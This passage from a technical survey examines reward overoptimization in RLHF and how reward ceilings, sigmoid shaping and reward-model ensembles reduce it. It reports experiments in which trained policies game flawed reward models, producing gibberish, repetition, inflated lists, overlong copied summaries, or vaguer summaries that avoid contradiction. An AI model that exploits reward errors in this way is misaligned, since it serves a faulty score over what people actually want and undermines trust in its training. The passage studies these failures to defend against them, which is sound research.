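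The threshold reward is thus conservative only at the top of the scale. The ceiling discounts very high scores, where overrated responses collect under strong optimization, but it also discounts high scores that are correct.

The team's most direct evidence on overoptimization comes from a separate experiment that tested the ceiling alone. They ran ARGS with Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF and raised the reward strength from 0.5 to 2. Without a ceiling, the average score rose, but the share of responses that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the unsteered ones fell below 40%. A ceiling of 5 on the reward for each token lowered the score and raised GPT-4's rating at the higher strengths. With a ceiling of 2, reward hacking did not appear at any strength they tried.

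Their theory explains this result only loosely. They prove that the divergence is at most T · B/β for a response of T tokens, where the factor T appears because the reward enters at every token. For 128 tokens, with rewards between 0 and 2 and a strength of 2, this bound is 512, whereas the divergence of best-of-60,000 is about 10.

A plain cap may also make responses worse. In the SHP ablation, it scored 3.29 under ARGS, slightly above the plain score's 3.26, but 2.96 under controlled decoding, below the plain score's 3.10. The team attributes the drop to the cap erasing the difference between a good response and an excellent one. However, the reward model that steered the decoding also did the scoring, so some of the lost points may have been undeserved.

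### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

Training offers a harder test than steering, since repeated updates can take the policy much further. An early proposal for a saturating reward in training came from Wang and colleagues. They call a response good if it would beat a chosen reference response, which under the Bradley-Terry model has probability σ(r − r_ref). They then ask for a policy that samples from the reference policy's good responses. By the formula for the penalized optimum, the reward that produces this policy at a penalty weight of 1 is

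log σ(r − r_ref).

Well below the reference score, this reward rises point for point with r. Above it, the reward flattens towards zero. Suppose one response would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. At β = 1, the raw scores multiply the ratio of the second response's probability to the first's by 10, while the log-sigmoid reward multiplies it by only 1.01. A reward model can hardly distinguish two such responses reliably, so the factor of 10 mostly amplifies noise.

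The reference score is the threshold. For helpfulness, the team set it high, at the 85th percentile of scores from the reference policy. For harmlessness, they used the score of a stock refusal. With a small PaLM 2 model as the policy, the log-sigmoid reward gave higher win rates than the raw score at every KL divergence tested, according to two separate judges. It also reduced list formatting and advice to consult a professional, two habits that the reward models scored too highly. At a given divergence, no other reward can produce a higher average raw score than the raw score itself, so the higher win rates must come from a difference between that average and what the judges counted as a win. Part of the difference is that a win rate ignores the size of a win. The decline in the two habits suggests that errors in the raw score also contributed.

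The log-sigmoid reward has a ceiling but no floor, so a very bad response can still produce a very large penalty. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues for limiting the reward on both sides and drops the logarithm. The resulting reward is σ(r − r_ref), which is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the new response is better than the reference response. It is averaged over several responses from the reference policy, although a single one worked about as well. The reward lies between 0 and 1, rises fastest at the start of training, when r is close to r_ref, and then levels off.

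They compared it with other rewards by training Gemma2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, for one pass through about 33,000 examples. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. The win rates below come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of test instructions, and are corrected for length. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the responses. MT-Bench is a set of two-turn conversations scored from 0 to 10.

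| Reward in training | Win rate against the starting model | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Plain score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Mean-std | 0.0% | 1.51 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Min-max | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Overoptimizing the plain score ruined the model. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, one policy trained this way wrote about "adaptive aeronautical nebulae". The sigmoid reward prevented this, and the model ended up much better than it started.

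The clipped score also limits the reward but did no better than the plain score, so a limit cannot fully explain the recovery. This is probably because the clipping limits follow the running mean, so the ceiling rises with the policy's scores. Min-max achieved most of the recovery, although once the lowest and highest scores have settled, it only shifts and divides the score, which is equivalent to using a larger β. Mean-std is also linear, but it weakens the reward less because it divides by the standard deviation, which is usually much smaller than the full range. In a related test, raising the penalty weight on the plain score from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the score and raised the win rate, as did a lower fixed ceiling. Much of the benefit in these runs therefore came from weaker optimization.

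The sigmoid's shape mattered more in longer training. During a second pass through the data, the win rate fell under min-max but held up under the sigmoid. Fu and colleagues describe this as a delay in the onset of reward hacking, and their settings support the cautious wording. With a reward of at most 1 and a penalty weight of 0.005, k is e²⁰⁰, so the ceiling places no practical limit on where the optimal policy lies and only slows the last part of the progress toward it.

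They also measured where the score becomes unreliable. The reward model's estimated probability of beating the reference response matched the judge's win rate up to about 0.8, and less closely above that. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points over the reference response. A designer can use this kind of measurement to decide how high to set the ceiling. The Stackelberg theorem doesn't help with that decision because it takes B as given. The measurement requires judgements from outside the reward model.

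The sigmoid also makes PPO training more stable, a benefit unrelated to errors in the score. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and very large rewards make that prediction unstable. Fu and colleagues prove a bound on the variance of the critic's target, but at their settings the bound is a million, which is too loose to be useful evidence. Their training curves are better evidence, and they show a steadier critic under the sigmoid. On HH-RLHF, PPO with the plain score drove the win rate of Gemma2-9B to zero, and the sigmoid kept it stable. The differences were smaller with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no critic and instead compares several responses to the same prompt. For Llama3.1-8B, the win rate fell from 68% to 52% under the plain score. It also fell under the sigmoid, but ended near 62%. For Qwen3-4B, neither reward led to a sustained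 decline, and the plain score finished slightly ahead, at 84% against 81%.

Direct preference optimization reached about 74% on Llama3.1-8B, well above both. Fu and colleagues also report that the sigmoid barely improved the win rate of the best checkpoint, where training would ideally have stopped. Its main advantage was that the policy stayed near its peak for longer, so a designer who missed the best moment to stop would lose less.

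## Combining several reward models

A ceiling lowers every very high score, including those of good responses. To lower only the wrong scores, a designer can look for disagreement between reward models trained for the same task, because a strange response that one model badly overrates may get an ordinary score from the others. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to measure reward uncertainty, ensembles of reward models are the most common method.

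### Building the ensemble

The members of an ensemble usually differ only in their random seed. The designer makes k copies of one pretrained model, gives each a scoring layer with different random starting weights, and fine-tunes every copy on the same comparisons in a different order. Splitting the data between the members would make them differ more, but each would be less accurate. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues therefore trained every member on all the data.

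Changing the training seed can change a reward model's scores considerably. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models built on Gemma-2B and trained on the same data. The variance of their scores for the same response averaged more than 4, or a standard deviation of about two points.

A designer also can't just keep the best seed, because ordinary validation does not identify it. In one of Coste and colleagues' experiments with five reward models, the model with the highest validation loss showed no overoptimization, while others with lower losses did.

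### Three ways to combine the scores

Let r₁, …, r_k be the members' scores for one response. The simplest rule takes their mean,

R = (r₁ + … + r_k)/k.

Worst-case optimization takes the lowest score,

R = min(r₁, …, r_k).

Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a multiple λ of the variance from the mean,

R = mean − λ · (average of (rᵢ − mean)²).

Taking the mean relies on the members' errors roughly cancelling. The mean is usually a better estimate than a single member's score, but it is not conservative. If one member overrates a response by e points and the rest are right, the mean of k members is e/k points too high, and strong optimization favours the responses with the largest e. Worst-case optimization relies on at least one member not overrating the response. The combined score is then not too high, but a single member that underrates a good response makes it too low. The variance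 penalty relies on the members disagreeing most where their mean is too high.

Suppose three members score three responses to the same prompt as follows.

| Response | Members' scores | True reward | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |
| B | 4.0, 1.5, 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.17 | 1.0 | 1.31 |
| C | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9 | 1.0 | 3.00 | 2.9 | 3.00 |

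Between A and B, the mean picks B because of the first member's mistake, while the other two rules pick A. The choice of rule matters more under strong optimization. If A and B are equally likely under the reference policy and β = 0.1, the optimal policy for the mean produces B about five times as often as A, while the optimal policy for the minimum produces A about 8,000 times as often as B.

All three rules fail on response C. Every member overrates it by about two points, so there is no disagreement to penalize and no low score to use instead. C scores one point higher than A under each rule, so a strongly optimized policy produces C almost every time.

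The variance penalty can also make the combined reward fall when one member's score rises. With λ = 0.5, this happens once that score is more than one point above the mean. If the first member had given B a score of 5.0 instead of 4.0, the mean would have risen to 2.5, but the penalized score would have fallen to 0.92.

### The first systematic test

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in Gao and colleagues' setting, with open models in place of OpenAI's. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion, and the gold model had 7 billion. Each ensemble had five members, usually trained on responses to 46,000 prompts. In half of the main experiments, they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

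The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500. Without label noise, the ensembles of 44-million-parameter models improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model. With label noise, the gain was up to about 75% (70% in the paper's abstract). Neither worst-case optimization nor the variance penalty showed any overoptimization. Optimizing the ensemble mean did lead to overoptimization under noise, but its final score was still well above those of the single models.

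These percentages depend on the arbitrary zero of the gold model's scale, so the table gives win rates, which are unaffected by it. The win rate is how often the final policy's response got a higher gold score than the response of a policy optimized against a single reward model, so 50% means no improvement. All comparisons use 25% label noise.

| Reward model size and optimizer | Mean | Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 |
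|---|---|---|
| 7 million, best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 44 million, best-of-n | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| 1.3 billion, best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 7 million, PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion, PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The 75% gain corresponds to winning about 58% of comparisons, a modest improvement. Ensembles of the largest reward models had the highest win rates under best-of-n, so the benefit persisted with larger models.

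Reinforcement learning was a harder test for the ensembles. Without a KL penalty, worst-case optimization and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large (β = 0.2), which substantially lowered the final score. The ensemble and the KL penalty therefore complement each other. The ensemble corrects some of the error in the score, and a small penalty keeps the policy away from responses where the corrected score is still wrong.

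The result held when the team raised label noise to 35%, and when they extended training from 3,000 steps to 10,000. With the longer training, the gold score stayed close to its best value, so a designer would not have had to find the right moment to stop.

In the sample answers, the policy trained with PPO on a single reward model correctly named the airport closest to Seattle, then kept repeating that it was a major hub. The policy trained with the variance penalty avoided this repetition but placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. Reward models of 44 million parameters probably cannot distinguish a right distance from a wrong one, and combining five of them does not add the missing knowledge.

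Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles would help as much when developers keep collecting new comparisons. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of data collection and training with the same gold model and built the ensemble from the reward models of successive rounds. Averaging these models did not significantly improve on using the latest one alone. Training a single reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better. With reward models of 160 million parameters instead of 70 million, the mean and worst-case ensembles improved most and by the fourth round did nearly as well as the single model trained on all the comparisons.

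This was a harder test for ensembles, because the early members had not been trained on responses from the later policies and the ensemble never had more than four members. The result suggests that a designer choosing between collecting more comparisons and training more reward models should start with the comparisons.

### Choosing the size, the weight and the rule

An ensemble of four or five reward models is probably large enough. Coste and colleagues found a noticeable gap between three members and four, but usually little difference between four and five. Averaging k members divides the variance of their independent errors by k, so four members remove 75% of it and a fifth removes another 5 percentage points. *POETS* (2026), which uses an ensemble of policies that each imply a reward function, found gains up to about eight members.

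Adding members also makes worst-case optimization stricter. If the members' errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of three scores is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the true reward, and the lowest of five is 1.16 below. When the members disagree equally about every response, this shift is the same for all responses and doesn't affect how they compare. It matters for good but unusual responses, which are marked down because the members disagree more about them.

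In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the variance penalty worked about equally well at most reasonable values of its weight λ, and 0.5 was best for best-of-n. In the example with A and B, A scores higher with any λ above about 0.1. But a weight that works for one ensemble may not suit another, because variance is measured in squared points. If every score doubles, the mean doubles and the variance quadruples, so the designer must halve λ to keep the same trade-off.

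Training against the mean reward moved the policy towards responses on which the reward models disagreed. With label noise, the variance between reward models grew about 2.5-fold during PPO under the mean, compared with about 20% under a variance penalty with λ = 0.1. The penalty is expected to limit this growth, so the smaller increase does not by itself show that the responses were better; the evidence for that is the gold score.

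The choice of rule seems to matter less for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning. In the table of win rates, the variance penalty beats the mean by at most 4 points under best-of-n, but by 7 and 8 points under PPO. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, also found little difference under best-of-n. They used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, where the true reward was whether the answer was right. The chosen answer was right for 12 problems with the mean, 13 with either the minimum or the variance penalty, and 9 with the best single model. The answers came from a model that solved only 3% of the problems on a typical attempt, so the test had little chance of showing a difference between the rules.

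Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also report small differences between the rules. The mean is usually the best or close to it, and the minimum is worse overall. The mean is therefore a reasonable default for best-of-n with moderate n. For reinforcement learning, Coste and colleagues' results favour using one of the conservative rules, and worst-case optimization has the advantage of having no weight to set.

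### Putting the members on one scale

The minimum and the variance make sense only if the members' scores are comparable. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that Bradley-Terry training does not guarantee this, because each member's scores for a prompt may include a different arbitrary constant. These constants shift the mean equally for every response, but under the other two rules they can change which response is chosen.

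If the first member's scores for this prompt were all five points lower, it would give response A −3.0 and response B −1.0, but every member's score difference between the two responses would stay the same. These would be the lowest scores for both responses, so worst-case optimization would pick B based only on the one member that overrates it. The variance penalty with λ = 0.5 would also pick B, scoring it −0.08 against −2.45 for A.

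Eisenstein and colleagues fix this during training by adding a small multiple of

(r(x, winner) + r(x, loser))²

to the loss, which pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite sides of zero and so removes the freedom to shift them. Another solution is to subtract each member's own score for a common reference response, which removes that member's constant exactly. The price is that any error a member makes on the reference response then enters all its scores for that prompt.

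Members can also differ in how widely they spread their scores. Afrin and Shihab subtract each member's mean score and divide by its standard deviation, both computed on separate data. They note that this does not remove constants that vary from prompt to prompt. Such constants may also account for part of the variance between the ten Gemma reward models. If the models' scales were not aligned, that variance overstates how much they disagreed about quality.

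### Sharing most of the network

Five separate reward models take five times the memory and computation of one. Sharing the network that processes the response avoids much of this increase, and the models then differ only in the layer, or head, that turns the network's output into a score. If the shared network has M parameters and each head has L, then k separate models have k(M + L) parameters and the shared version has M + kL. For a network with 7 billion parameters, each extra head adds only a few thousand.

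*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) compared a reward model with three heads on one network to an ensemble of three separate reward models, using the minimum of the three scores in both cases. The policy and the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, the gold model had 6.7 billion, and a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With a single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell during prolonged PPO. The multi-head model largely prevented the fall and reached a gold score similar to the ensemble's. The paper shows these results in curves averaged over three seeds and gives no figure for the difference, so the multi-head model may still score slightly lower than the ensemble.

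The saving in training was larger than the saving in parameters. The separate models each needed three passes through the data to prevent overoptimization, or nine full-network passes in total, whereas the multi-head model needed one.

An error in the shared network affects every head. A compromise is to give each member its own low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights that slightly modifies the shared network. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, tested this with three members and a 7-billion-parameter policy. Under best-of-n, with n up to 200, the adapters did as well as three separate models, and both did better than separate heads alone. Under PPO, the adapters scored 4.35 ± 0.12 on MT-Bench and the heads 4.20 ± 0.10, so the adapters' advantage there is uncertain.

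Zhang and colleagues also found no significant difference between using the mean and subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from it, possibly because members with so much in common disagree too little for a penalty to matter. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) reports that adapters trained in the ordinary way were too similar to measure uncertainty well, and adds a term to the training loss to make them differ more.

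### The worst case within a chosen set

Worst-case optimization resembles the minimax design that Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld recommend when costs are unknown, with the ensemble's members in place of the possible cost functions. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, make the connection explicit by treating the members as an uncertainty set. To find the worst case, they average each member's scores over the policy's responses and take the lowest average, whereas Coste and colleagues take the lowest score for each response.

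Suppose one reward model in an ensemble scores two responses 3 and 1, and another scores them 1 and 3. A policy that gives each response half the time averages 2 under either model, so its worst case by Yan and colleagues' definition is 2. Taking the minimum score for each response separately gives both a 1, so the policy averages 1. The first calculation is closer to minimax design, where a single unknown cost function applies to everyone. The second is more pessimistic because it allows a different model to be right about each response.

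Yan and colleagues consider optimizing only the worst-case reward too cautious, so they optimize a weighted average of the worst-case reward and an ordinary reward. With Llama3-8B, a policy several times larger than that of Coste and colleagues, they report better results than standard RLHF on a range of benchmarks. These results are encouraging for a model of this size, but they do not show whether a gold score rises and then falls as optimization continues.

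A softer worst case links the minimum to the variance penalty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a combined reward from robust optimization, which for an ensemble with equally weighted members is

R = −β · log(average of exp(−rᵢ/β)),

where β is the weight of the KL penalty. For large β this is close to the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance, and as β approaches zero it becomes the minimum. Response B gets 1.59 at β = 1 and 1.01 at β = 0.01, almost exactly its lowest score. With a light KL penalty, the formula thus supports something close to worst-case optimization. Bayesian inference leads to the same formula with both minus signs removed, which raises the score when members disagree: at β = 1, B would get 3.03. Accounting for uncertainty does not by itself make a reward conservative.

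Minimax design and worst-case optimization protect only against the possibilities in the chosen set. The admissions threshold of 0.75 kept errors to a tenth only for a reach between 0.15 and 0.35. If the true reach is 0.45, everyone from 0.30 upwards passes and the error rises to a fifth. The school can guard against this by choosing a wider range. The designer of an ensemble cannot choose the set as directly, because it contains whatever reward models the different seeds produce. A fourth member would protect against response C only if it scored C below A, but Eisenstein and colleagues found faults that every member of an ensemble rewarded.

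## Errors that every member shares

The members of an ensemble can overrate the same response because they learned from the same comparisons or because they began as copies of the same pretrained model. A designer can remove the second cause by starting each member from a different pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues at Google pretrained their own models to measure how much this helps.

### Different fine-tuning or different pretraining

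The team pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of web text. The team then fine-tuned each model five times per task with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The five members of an ensemble came either from one pretrained model (a fine-tuning ensemble, as in the experiments of Coste and colleagues) or from five different ones (a pretraining ensemble).

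The three tasks were summarizing a Reddit post (TL;DR), writing the next reply in a dialogue (Helpfulness), and writing a summary of a news article that is consistent with the article (XSum/NLI). The reward models for TL;DR and Helpfulness learned from human comparisons, and those for XSum/NLI learned from examples labelled for whether one text follows from another. Two larger models evaluated the results. One was a reward model built on T5-XXL and trained on the same data as the others. The other was PaLM-2-Large, a general language model that had not seen the reward data and picked the better of two responses.

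The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on validation data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. They differed much more on responses that one of them had selected. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, the average score it gave rose by 2.21 points. The average rose by 1.96 points when reward models from the same pretrained model scored the summaries, and by 1.68 points when those from other pretrained models did. Part of the error therefore comes from the pretrained model, and fine-tuning it again with a new seed reproduces that part.

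The next table shows how often the best-of-n response got a higher T5-XXL score than a response from the reference policy, with n = 64 for TL;DR and n = 32 for Helpfulness.

| Task and reward model size | Single reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | Pretraining ensemble, mean | Pretraining ensemble, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% | 72.7% |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% | 84.1% |
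| TL;DR, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% | 74.1% |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% | 77.6% |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% | 79.2% |

Pretraining ensembles beat fine-tuning ensembles by 1.1 to 3.6 points when the members' rewards were averaged, which roughly doubled the benefit of using an ensemble in most rows. PaLM-2 evaluations also showed this advantage on TL;DR. On Helpfulness, they showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble, although both beat a single reward model.

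The minimum did worse than the mean in every row except the first, whereas worst-case optimization was among the best rules in Coste and colleagues' experiments. The size of the members' individual errors may explain the difference. Conservative rules did better only in the first row, on TL;DR with small reward models, where Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that the members' scores vary more. Coste and colleagues also used small reward models, and trained many of them on deliberately mislabelled comparisons, so their members probably made large individual errors. When individual errors are small, the minimum mostly throws away the information in the other four scores. The two papers do not conflict directly on reinforcement learning, because Eisenstein and colleagues give no figures for the minimum there.

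The two kinds of ensemble differed more clearly in reinforcement learning. The table gives the average T5-XXL score of policies trained with different penalty weights β.

| Task and reward model size | β | Single reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | Pretraining ensemble, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 770 million | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
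| Helpfulness, 220 million | 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| | 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| | 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

On TL;DR, the lowest penalty led to overoptimization with the single reward model and the fine-tuning ensemble, but not with the pretraining ensemble. On Helpfulness, with the smallest reward models, all three fell from their peaks, the pretraining ensemble by 0.53 points, the fine-tuning ensemble by 1.46 and the single reward model by 1.78.

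With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the T5-XXL score did not decline for either kind of ensemble, and their means on TL;DR were nearly equal, at 2.37 and 2.36. But T5-XXL was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles and may share their errors. Win rates judged by PaLM-2 did fall as these policies moved further from the reference policy.

### Faults that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues then compared the optimized responses with the preference data and found five large changes that the pretraining ensembles had not prevented. On Helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data. Annotators had therefore not favored lists. On TL;DR, the summaries doubled in length, and so did their longest overlap with the original post. Annotators had slightly preferred longer summaries and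 more copying, but training exaggerated both preferences far beyond anything in the data.

On XSum/NLI, the summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers. A summary that makes few specific claims is less likely to contradict the article, and every reward model gave such summaries higher scores. Ensembles of either kind helped little on this task.

These measurements show that all the members pushed the policy's style in the same direction, far outside the range of responses for which people had given preferences. The changes in style do not by themselves prove that the responses got worse, since some users may prefer a list. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the shared direction to extrapolation. Ensemble members tend to score responses differently near the boundary between good and bad, but far from the training data they may all extend the same pattern.

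### What averaging removes

Afrin and Shihab analyse the problem by splitting each member's error into a shared part and a part of its own. In the simplest version, member j gives a response the score

r_j = q + c + u_j,

where q is the true quality, c is the shared error and u_j is the member's own error. Suppose that c and all the u_j are independent and average zero, and that the u_j have equal variance. The error of the mean of J members is then c plus the average of the u_j, and its variance is

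v = Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

Adding members shrinks only the second term. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a convergence rate for the mean of separately trained reward models and uses it to explain why ensembles mitigate reward hacking. In this notation, however, the mean converges to q + c, which equals the true quality only if the shared error c is zero.

Let σ² be the error variance of one member, so that σ² = Var(c) + Var(u), and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of two members. Two members have only c in common, so ρ = Var(c)/σ². Substituting this into the formula for v gives

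v = σ² · (1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J.

The mean of J independent members would have an error variance of σ²/J. The ensemble is therefore only as good as

J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent members. This effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, however many members the designer adds.

The variance v also limits how far best-of-n can be misled. The error of the selected response cannot be larger than the largest error among the n candidates. If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v, then for any t > 0 the expected largest error is at most

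(log n)/t + t·v/2.

This expression is smallest at t = √(2 log n / v), where it equals

√(2v log n).

On average, therefore, the ensemble's mean overstates the selected response's reward by no more than this amount, apart from any constant it adds to every response to the prompt. The table gives the amount for five members, with n = 32 and σ = 1. The last column is the expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the five scores.

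| ρ | Effective number of members | v | Bound on overstatement | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.20 | 1.18 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.60 | 2.04 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 0.92 | 2.53 | 0.08 |

The bound is 2.63 for a single reward model. Five members with independent errors reduce it by 55%, but five members whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 reduce it by only 4%. As the correlation rises, the members disagree less even though their mean becomes less reliable.

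The bound is better for comparing ensembles than for predicting their errors. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations with normally distributed errors, the selected response's overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound. The bound also assumes that errors follow the same distribution for all candidates, but a policy in training can move towards responses with larger errors. Afrin and Shihab say their guarantee does not cover this case.

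### How much error evaluators share in practice

Language models from different developers share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers as judges. The models labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets about logical relations between sentences, and the correct label for each item was the majority choice of 100 people. By the formula above, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18, 2.35 and 2.48 independent judges on the three datasets. On RewardBench, which tests choosing the better of two responses and is therefore the closest of the four to reward modelling, they were equivalent to 1.99.

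On the first dataset, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so any number of similar judges would be worth at most about 2.6 independent ones. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 items, and that label was wrong 9.1% of the time. With independent judges of the same accuracy, the rate would have been about 0.02%.

Choosing judges from different developers helped little. On the first dataset, errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each developer lowered the effective number to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step also lowered it, to 1.94. The more sophisticated voting rules that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy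 and that of a panel of independent judges.

Some of these errors come from ambiguous items, where the majority label is open to dispute. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was only 2.67. A more important limitation is that the judges labelled a fixed set of items, whereas a reward model scores responses that a policy has learned to produce.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on school mathematics problems, using language models' evaluations of its solutions as the reward. Replacing a single evaluator with several made the reward curve smoother, but long training ended in the same collapse, with the combined evaluators' reward still rising as the share of correct answers fell.

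### Why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

A designer who has only the members' scores cannot separate a response's true quality q from the shared error c, because adding any amount to q and subtracting it from c leaves every score unchanged. Afrin and Shihab call this an identification limit. In the earlier example, the members gave response C scores of 3.0, 3.1 and 2.9, although its true reward was 1.0. They could have given the same scores to a response whose true reward was 3.0. No combining rule or measure of disagreement can distinguish the two cases. To do so, the designer needs an outside measure of quality or an assumption about how the shared errors arise.

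Disagreement can still reveal the members' own errors, but experiments suggest that the signal is weak even on ordinary responses. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained one reward model on a full set of human comparisons of summaries and used its predictions to generate new labels, so they knew the true probability of every label. They then trained ensembles on part of the relabelled data and checked whether the members disagreed most where their combined prediction was furthest from the true probability. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error ranks.

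In a separate experiment with 4,096 human labels, labeling the comparisons on which the members disagreed most gave no significant improvement over labeling comparisons chosen at random.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model, and the results of Eisenstein and colleagues support this. *RewardUQ* also finds that model size and initialization affect the performance of uncertainty-aware reward models more than the other design choices it compares. Gleave and Irving also suggested that ensembles of thousands of models might be sufficient. By Afrin and Shihab's analysis, an ensemble that large would measure the variance of u_j very precisely but would give no information about c.

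### A small test with real reward models

Afrin and Shihab tested their analysis on existing reward models in two audits. In the first, a panel of four reward models chose the best of 32 responses to each of 200 prompts, and a fifth measured quality. The panel had an effective size of about 1.5. With four judges instead of one, the overstatement fell from 1.19 to 0.80 for responses from one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for responses from another. The quality lost by not choosing the best candidate fell much less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. An ensemble can therefore overstate quality considerably less than a single judge without choosing much better responses.

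This comparison did not separate the effect of panel size from the choice of judges. The second audit separated them by testing all 31 panels that can be formed from five judges, on the 120 mathematics problems described earlier. The full panel chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and reduced the overstatement by 0.107 (interval 0.080 to 0.139). No rule clearly beat the plain mean at choosing correct answers, not even a weighting based on the judges' error correlations.

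The test covered only one kind of task and the answers of one weak language model with 360 million parameters. Three of the five judges were versions of the same model, DeBERTa. Only 44 of the 120 problems had a correct answer among their 32 candidates, so the other 76 could not show any difference in accuracy between the rules.

### Checking before adding members

Before adding more members, a designer can estimate ρ by comparing the members' scores with an outside measure, either a verifier, such as an exact check of a mathematical answer, or human ratings. The responses should come from the optimized policy, because errors on ordinary responses may be less correlated. The designer puts the scores and the outside measure on a common scale, subtracts the outside measure from each score to get the errors, and then subtracts each member's average error on the prompt. The correlations between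 the members' remaining errors give ρ. Kohli's estimates of the effective number stabilized after about 200 to 300 labelled items. A guaranteed bound needs far more data. Afrin and Shihab's certified bound was uninformative with 80 pairs of responses, and they calculate that a useful one would need about 100,000.

Noise in the outside measure makes the shared error look larger than it is. If a rater scores a response one point too low, every member appears to overrate it by one extra point. In a simulation where the true v was 0.625, ratings with a noise variance of 0.5 raised the estimate to 1.12. Afrin and Shihab correct for this by using two outside measures with independent noise. The designer computes the members' errors relative to each measure and takes the covariance between the two sets of errors, in which the noise cancels on average. This brought the estimate back to 0.62.

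Two learned judges may not be suitable for this purpose. The two that Afrin and Shihab tried had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Ratings from two people are a better choice where no verifier exists, although any bias the raters share will still count as true quality.

The estimate of ρ indicates how much adding another member would help. If five members have a correlation of 0.5, adding five more raises the effective number from 1.67 to 1.82 and lowers the bound for n = 32 from 2.04 to 1.95. Keeping five members but reducing the correlation to 0.25, for instance by starting from different pretrained models, raises the effective number to 2.5 and lowers the bound to 1.67. Kohli recommends treating a panel's results with caution when its effective number is less than half its actual size, which for five members means a correlation above 0.25.

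## Averaging the weights of reward models

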